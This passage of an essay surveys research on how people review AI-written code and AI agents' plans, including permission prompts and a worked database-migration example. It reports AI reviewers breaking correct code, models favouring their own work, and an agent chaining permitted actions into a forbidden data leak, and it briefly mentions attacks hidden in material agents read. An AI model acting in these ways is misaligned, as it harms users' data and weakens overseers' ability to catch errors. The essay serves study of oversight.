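The finding that people exchange 11.8 percent more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code also comes from this study. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase is about one extra comment in every five conversations. Some of the extra discussion had little to do with understanding. In one example, an agent offered to submit part of its work as a separate change, and the reviewer learned that it could not create one only after asking where the change was.

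The researchers identified AI agents by their account names, so anything a person wrote with AI help and posted from their own account counted as human. The data also predate the latest models, which may make better suggestions.

### Reading with an AI's comments in view

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* reports a 2024 experiment on what happens when reviewers see an AI's comments before they start. Twenty-nine developers, all but one of them professionals, completed 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted problems. A third of the reviews started without comments, a third with comments by GPT-4, and a third with comments that covered every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last set themselves but told participants that it came from an AI.

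Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 for those who started without them, but the extra problems were mostly minor. Both groups found a median of 50 percent of the problems planted in the code, which independent developers had rated as more serious. GPT-4's comments already covered 42 percent of the planted problems on average, so the reviewers who started from them added few of their own. These reviewers also tended to comment on the lines GPT-4 had pointed to, while people working alone looked in more varied places.

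Reviews took an average of 56 minutes with GPT-4's comments and 42 without them. Reviewers' average confidence was 3.7 out of 5 with the comments and 3.5 without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The complete set of comments is more relevant to the future. Reviewers who received it kept nearly all the comments and so reported almost all the planted problems, but they took 57 minutes on average and were not significantly more confident. The researchers suggest that even a correct list of problems doesn't help people understand the program.

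GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably find more of the planted problems. Reviewers' tendency to focus on the code the AI comments on may have changed less, because it comes from people rather than the model. This tendency does less harm as the AI misses fewer defects, but it still leaves parts of the code that no person has read closely. The researchers recommended showing the AI's comments only after reviewers have finished their own reading. But 57 percent of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey use AI comments to understand a change or decide where to look.

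Of those developers, 78 percent thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent thought it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up with the number of changes than people who didn't, possibly because heavy workloads had driven them to use it. Forty-six percent worried, at least half the time, that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. Developers offered helpful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, such as long-winded comments, but none for the worry that their own review was insufficient.

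### Letting AI decide

When no person checks an AI reviewer's work, its false alarms can do as much harm as the bugs it misses. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solve 116 programming puzzles. A second AI pass then reviewed each solution without running it and submitted either the original or a rewritten version. Hidden tests determined whether the submitted program worked.

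| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Repaired | Broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude | GPT | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| GPT | GPT | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT | Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |

GPT-5.5's review made Claude's work worse because it replaced 13 correct programs with faulty ones. Other researchers have seen the same tendency to find fault with correct code, which *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) calls overcorrection. A person who understood the code could have rejected the bad rewrites, and a good set of tests could have caught them. The experiment used short, self-contained puzzles, so the reviewer had all the requirements. Maya's change would have been harder to review because the reviewer would not have had them all.

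Maddila and colleagues report on real changes that Meta released without a colleague reviewing them first. If ARCTIC finds that the code matches its purpose and that nothing needs scrutiny, the author can confirm that the change is correct and merge it. A person therefore still approves the change, but that person also wrote the code or prompted the agent.

Meta has attributed no defects to these changes, but engineers reverted 0.33 percent of them, compared with 0.17 percent of ordinary changes. One would expect a lower rate, since the system picked changes that seemed safe. Meta's RADAR system also does this, with better results. But 0.33 percent is only about one change in 300, so in a new program a few reverts could account for the difference. People also revert changes for reasons other than defects, and a defect like the double charge might not appear for months.

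### When author and reviewer share blind spots

A second reviewer helps most by catching what the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of defects, 9 percent get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 30 percent do when they miss the same ones. An AI reviewer may therefore add little when it has the same weaknesses as the AI that wrote the code.

In the GitHub projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents seldom reviewed code that an agent had written. In 94 percent of the 928 conversations where one did, the agent was reviewing its own work.

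*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how far reviewers' findings overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, to which 150 errors were added. In one comparison, a fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. The two models together found 85, while two Claude sessions together found 64. Using a different model therefore helped, but both models missed the other 65 errors, or 43 percent.

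If the two models' misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54 errors. They missed more, which suggests shared weaknesses, although some errors may be hard for any reviewer to spot. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the benefit may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song used a program to match findings to the planted errors and did not check its results by hand.

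The puzzle experiment also suggests that a reviewer's ability matters more than whether it is a different model from the author. Claude got ten puzzles wrong, and GPT-5.5 repaired three of them, no more than Claude did when it reviewed its own answers. GPT-5.5 got 33 wrong and repaired 21 of them itself, while Claude repaired 26.

Different models can also make the same mistakes when they write code. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defense program. In the repeat, AI agents from several companies wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the resulting versions, 48 passed a preliminary test and were then each run on a million inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with the 115 expected if their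 failures had been unrelated.

Many of the faulty versions contained the same geometry error. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. Still, when three versions voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

The people in the 1986 experiment also failed together more often than chance would predict, so shared blind spots alone are no reason to prefer a human reviewer. Maya and Daniel shared one too. There is some evidence that the overlap between models may grow as they improve. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer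 about 60 percent of the time.

Models may also overrate their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), they rated their own code as more correct than identical code credited to another model. But a model can also prefer its own code because of its style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over those of DeepSeek, another model, 75 percent of the time. Much of this preference came from favoring code with documentation, and no clear preference remained once the researchers made the style uniform. Hiding the author's name would therefore not be enough to prevent the bias, since a reviewer could still favor well-documented code without knowing who wrote it.

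For Maya's change, how much an AI reviewer can see may matter more than which company made the reviewer. Two very different models would probably both miss the double charge if they saw only her 20 lines. A model that could also read the reference-number code and the payment company's rules might find it, even if the same model had written the loop. Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that AI often lacks this kind of context, especially in large or old codebases, where much of the knowledge is in people's heads. The colleague who wrote the reference-number code would have had that knowledge when reviewing the change.

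### If AI found every defect

Even if an AI reviewer could find every defect, someone would still have to decide what counts as a defect. Whether a customer should wait five hours for an answer depends on what the shop wants, and Maya's code works equally well either way. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71 percent of developers said their reviews now focus more on matters like purpose and design, and 56 percent said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem.

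A team also needs to be able to repair its system when conditions change. If the payment company stopped recognizing repeated reference numbers after an hour, code that had been correct would start charging customers twice. An agent might write the repair, but somebody would have to decide whether to stop all retries in the meantime and which customers to refund. Oertel and colleagues began their experiment with the concern that developers must be able to step in when AI tools reach their limits. Some participants had changed how they used AI because they understood generated code less well, while others accepted the weaker understanding.

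Someone also has to answer for the result. Daniel can sign an approval without understanding the change, and the company can hold him to it. But he can't explain to a customer or an auditor why the software took the money twice, or promise that it won't happen again, unless he or a colleague understands the payment code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes keeping people at the main decision points to preserve judgment, accountability and the team's understanding. These benefits would mostly be lost if those people always agreed with the AI, and the paper lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, as an unsolved problem.

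Review has also been a way to learn. Sixty-two percent of Newman and colleagues' respondents said review now feels less like an opportunity for mentoring. Forty-three percent agreed that it had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, while 38 percent disagreed. One interviewee had built an AI reviewer but hesitated to let it run on its own, because reviewing was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product. Agarwal and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which people who review less closely learn less about the code and become worse at reviewing it.

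If an AI can explain any part of a system on request, people may not need to understand it in advance. Programmers already work this way with code that former colleagues left behind, and it may be enough for a page layout that is easy to change back. It is riskier for payments, where people may have to act during an outage and need to know what to ask. Even if an AI had explained Maya's loop perfectly, Daniel would have had to suspect that an earlier attempt might have succeeded before he could ask whether the fifth could charge the card again.

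## Whether the findings apply to long AI-generated plans

So far Daniel has reviewed code that already existed. If Maya uses an agent that works from a plan, someone has to judge a list of steps before the code is written. Researchers know much less about how people review plans than about how they review code, so some lessons from code review may not carry over.

### How plan approval works

In a tool such as Cursor, a developer describes a task, and the agent reads the code, identifies the relevant files and writes a plan. The agent carries out the plan once the developer has edited or accepted it. For *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub and found 85 saved plans in ten of them. The plans averaged 876 words, and the longest had 5,227. At 240 words a minute, the average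 plan takes under four minutes to read and the longest about 22. But 66 of the 85 plans came from a single project, so these lengths may not be typical.

The plans most often listed the steps, the files to change and the tests to run. Developers never revised 78 of the plans after first saving them, though they may have edited them before then.

Developers also plan in order to understand the task themselves. One developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) finished planning with a clear idea of how the features should work and said that planning had solved many problems before any code existed. Others asked several agents to help with a plan and looked for gaps where the agents disagreed. A developer who works this way knows the plan as an author does, but a colleague who only approves it is in Daniel's position.

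### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a similar arrangement for much larger tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug. In his open agency model, people set a goal and AI systems propose different plans for reaching it. Other AI systems compare and criticize the plans to help people choose one. Further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, and people revise it as results come in. Drexler contrasts this with a single powerful agent that makes its own plans, possibly in secret, and whose goals people may have only one chance to set.

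People need to know what they want, including requirements they would normally leave unsaid, such as charging each customer only once. They also need to see how the plans differ, judge whether a critic's objection matters and recognize which steps they could not undo. They don't need to understand how the AI systems work or read everything the systems produce.

Drexler writes in a footnote that people may be able to interpret the plans "with caveats", and that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. Rejecting them removes plans that nobody can judge, but a well-explained plan can still be wrong. The critics may all miss the same flaw, as AI reviewers from different companies sometimes did with errors planted in code.

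### How plans differ from code

A plan is usually much shorter than the code it leads to, and it states the intent more directly. A reviewer who dislikes the approach can also object before anyone has built it.

A plan is short because it leaves things out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command. For example, "Copy the customer records" may be a sensible step even if the agent later copies them to the wrong server.

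Reviewers can test code by running it, but they usually can't test a plan without carrying it out. For a computer to check a plan as rigorously as Lean checks a proof, someone would first have to state exactly what the plan must achieve and how the real system behaves.

The effects of a plan can also be harder to reverse. A team can restore the previous version of its code, but it can't unsend an email to every customer. If an agent asks for approval only after taking such a step, the person can no longer prevent it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore treats previewing a plan and confirming an individual step as separate safeguards, and recommends drafts, dry runs and staged execution where the task allows them.

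### A ten-step plan to move a database

Suppose the shop wants to move its customer database, which has 200,000 records, to a new server. An agent proposes this plan:

1. Back up the old database.
2. Create an empty database on the new server.
3. Remove duplicate customers from the old database, keeping the newest record for each email address.
4. Copy all the records to the new database.
5. Confirm that both databases hold the same number of records.
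6. Connect a test version of the shop to the new database and run the automated tests.
7. Switch the real shop over at 3 a.m.
8. Watch for errors for 24 hours.
9. Delete the old database and its backup.
10. Update the documentation.

The plan's third step destroys data. The database contains 10,000 pairs of records that share an email address. In 9,600 pairs, the older record is an empty, abandoned account. The other 400 pairs belong to couples who share an email address, and the step deletes one partner's account, order history and store credit.

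A reader can skim the plan in less than a minute and learn its aim and the general order of the work. The plan seems careful because it includes a backup, a count, tests and a day of monitoring. Removing duplicates before a move also seems sensible, so a quick reader would probably approve the plan.

Someone who reads the whole plan closely can see how the steps affect each other. The count in step 5 comes after the deletion, so both databases contain 190,000 records and the check passes. Step 9 then deletes the only remaining copies a day after the switch, before most of the affected customers have tried to log in. The reader can tell that a mistake in step 3 would be permanent, but whether there is one depends on whether two customers ever share an email address. The plan doesn't mention this, though a colleague in customer service might know at once.

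A trial run on a full copy of the database would show that step 3 deletes 10,000 records. It could also reveal problems that no reader could find, such as the data taking nine hours to copy. But the automated tests might still pass, so someone would have to inspect the deleted records or compare the total store credit before and after.

A smaller trial on 1,000 randomly chosen records would probably miss the problem. The chance that both records of any given pair end up in the sample is about one in 40,000. With 10,000 pairs, the sample has a 78 percent chance of containing no complete pair, and step 3 would then delete nothing. The chance that the sample includes even one of the 400 couples is about 1 percent.

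One plan that Abubakar and colleagues found handles a similar risk better. Under it, a project moves its automated testing to a new service but must prove that the replacement works before anyone shuts down the old one. The shop could likewise copy every record first, remove duplicates only from the new database and keep the old one for a year. Staff could then restore a missing account when a customer complained, and whoever approved the plan would not have needed to know about the couples.

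### When people edited an assistant's plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people supervise an AI assistant on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The assistant wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out. It ran on GPT-3.5, which is now outdated. One group could edit the plans, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither.

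Editing did not improve the results overall. Experts rated the plans from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 or 3.7 with it, a small but statistically significant drop. The assistant achieved the right result 54 percent of the time when people could not intervene, 47 percent when they could only edit the plan, 53 percent when they could only oversee the actions, and 56 percent when they could do both. Overall, these differences were not statistically significant.

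The effect of editing depended on the plan. A currency task required two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step, and the assistant could perform only one action per step. Without editing, the assistant failed every time. When people could edit the plan, it succeeded in 10–13 percent of cases. In a task about setting an alarm, the original plan was correct, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from 89–95 percent to 75–82 percent.

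The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Among those who couldn't edit, between 80 and 89 percent trusted the currency plan, which always failed. For the three correct plans, the figures ranged from 81 to 97 percent, so people trusted the failing plan almost as often as the correct ones. The tutorial had explained that each step could perform only one action, but the plan contained no reminder, so participants, like Daniel, had to connect what they were reading with a fact about the system. The researchers suspect that the plans seemed trustworthy because they were clear and logically organized.

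Participants' trust was no more accurate when they could edit the plans. Only about half of all judgments were right by the study's measure, but that measure is a little strict because it treats trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. One such plan still led to the right result 78 percent of the time when nobody intervened.

Overseeing the assistant's actions helped more consistently. In a travel task with a correct plan, the assistant often picked an unsuitable itinerary. It succeeded about 6 percent of the time on its own and about 23 percent of the time when people could correct its actions. More generally, 235 of the 717 cases that started from a top-quality plan failed, mostly because the assistant got a detail of an action wrong or produced no valid action. Today's models would fail less often, but someone who approves only the plan still can't catch these errors.

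One participant suggested planning, testing, observing the result and then returning to the plan. The researchers similarly propose that the assistant first complete a simulated run so that people can decide where to step in.

### Questions that make people think about a plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions make people more critical of AI plans. The 214 participants reviewed plans for writing tasks, such as summarizing an article, along with the resulting drafts. Three of the five plans each contained one planted error, such as a missing or incorrect step.

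One group of participants had to pick a step and identify an assumption the AI might have made. A second group had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without making the task more demanding. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, however, so their opinions were a poor guide to what worked. Asking both questions did not seem to help further and may have done harm.

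The question about assumptions seems well suited to the database plan. Someone who asked what step 3 assumes could quickly find the assumption that each email address belongs to one customer, and check it. But the shop would not have a finished draft to look at, as the participants did, and a deleted account is harder to fix than a bad summary.

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), He, Kim and colleagues observed 13 people at an industry research lab as they repaired flawed AI plans. Ten inspected the plan thoroughly before running it, while three preferred to run it early and see what failed. Later in the sessions, participants grew tired and started to accept plausible results without checking them.

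A trial run helps most when it fails visibly. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that made the automated checks fail, but when the checks passed despite a mistake, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code's correctness at 4 or 5 out of 5. These tasks involved code, but a trial of the database plan could create the same false confidence, since its count and its tests would pass.

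### Approving one action at a time

Coding agents can also ask for permission before individual actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. People seem to treat these requests differently from plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of plans. This may be because they think harder about plans. But most of the single actions are probably harmless, and a user may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach, so neither figure measures understanding.

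Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a shop's employees would. Willison finds it plausible that auto mode is safer than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still get through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

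Many users have already stopped approving each action. According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some may therefore have replaced approval with supervision. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8 percent of software practitioners said they review an agent's changes step by step.

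Even someone who reads every request can miss harm that builds up over several steps. Step 9 of the database plan looks like routine tidying unless the reader remembers step 3. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested this kind of problem with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

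The researchers compared four ways of presenting such requests, with 20 people in each group. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
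| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

This is one of the few studies to measure both understanding and decisions. The groups that understood more also approved fewer unsafe requests. Those groups also had more information, so the averages don't prove that better understanding caused the better decisions. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a link that ran through several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

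### Which lessons from code review carry over

Reviewers found code easier to judge when they had agreed on a solution with the author beforehand. Developers say much the same about working with agents, and one quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) finds that code based on their own specification takes "a lot less effort to review". But everyone in the currency task knew the goal, and most people still trusted a plan that couldn't achieve it. Prior agreement probably helps people more with noticing that a plan pursues the wrong goal than with noticing that it pursues the right goal badly.

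Microsoft's engineers rated the reason for a change as the most important thing to know about it. The results on assumptions suggest that reviewers of plans should be made to consider what each risky step assumes. It's less clear that agents should explain more, because reviewers already trust clear and orderly plans more than they should. Some practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* also skip the reasoning agents display because there is too much of it.

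Reviewers who know a system would probably be better at reviewing plans for it, and the database example suggests why, but nobody seems to have compared them with reviewers who don't. Experience with AI doesn't seem to be a substitute for knowing the system. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people with a better knowledge of the programming language fixed more of the hidden mistakes, but those who used AI agents more frequently did no better. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people familiar with AI assistants trusted them more but got no better results.

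The case for limiting the size of plans is mostly conjecture. Reviewers found fewer defects in large code changes, and a long plan could overload them in the same way. But no experiment here compared short plans with long ones. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw one of the two fuller displays approved 33 of 120 unsafe requests in 12-step workflows and 35 of 120 in shorter ones, so there was no sign that more steps led people to approve more unsafe requests. But a plan of 5,000 words might contain far more than twelve steps.

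Some evidence supports checking work in stages. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced task completion time by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. These results concern speed and preference, so they don't show that people caught more mistakes.

### What a length limit would cost

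Suppose a team won't review plans longer than 500 words. The longest plan that Abubakar and colleagues found would have to be split into 11. Reading them all would still take about 22 minutes. But if each had to wait three hours for approval, as Maya's change did, and the agent couldn't start one before finishing the previous one, the total wait would grow from three hours to 33. The team would also lose some of the benefit of detailed plans, which one developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* credited with letting agents run "for days without interruption".

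Shorter plans could even be more dangerous. If step 3 of the database plan were in one document and step 9 in another, a reviewer might never see them together. An agent could also meet the limit by leaving out details. "Remove duplicate customers" is shorter than the original step 3, but it omits that the agent will identify duplicates by email address. More approvals might also make reviewers less attentive, as they did for Anthropic's testers, though those testers were approving commands rather than plans.

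For the large tasks that Drexler has in mind, the best plan may be too complicated for anyone to follow fully. A team that insists on a readable plan would then have to accept a worse one, and nobody has measured how much worse. One compromise is to allow a long plan but require a short list of the steps that can't be undone, with the assumptions behind each. For the shop, this list would include step 9 and the assumption that nothing of value was lost in step 3. If the shop postponed step 9 for a year, it would only have to keep storing an old database.
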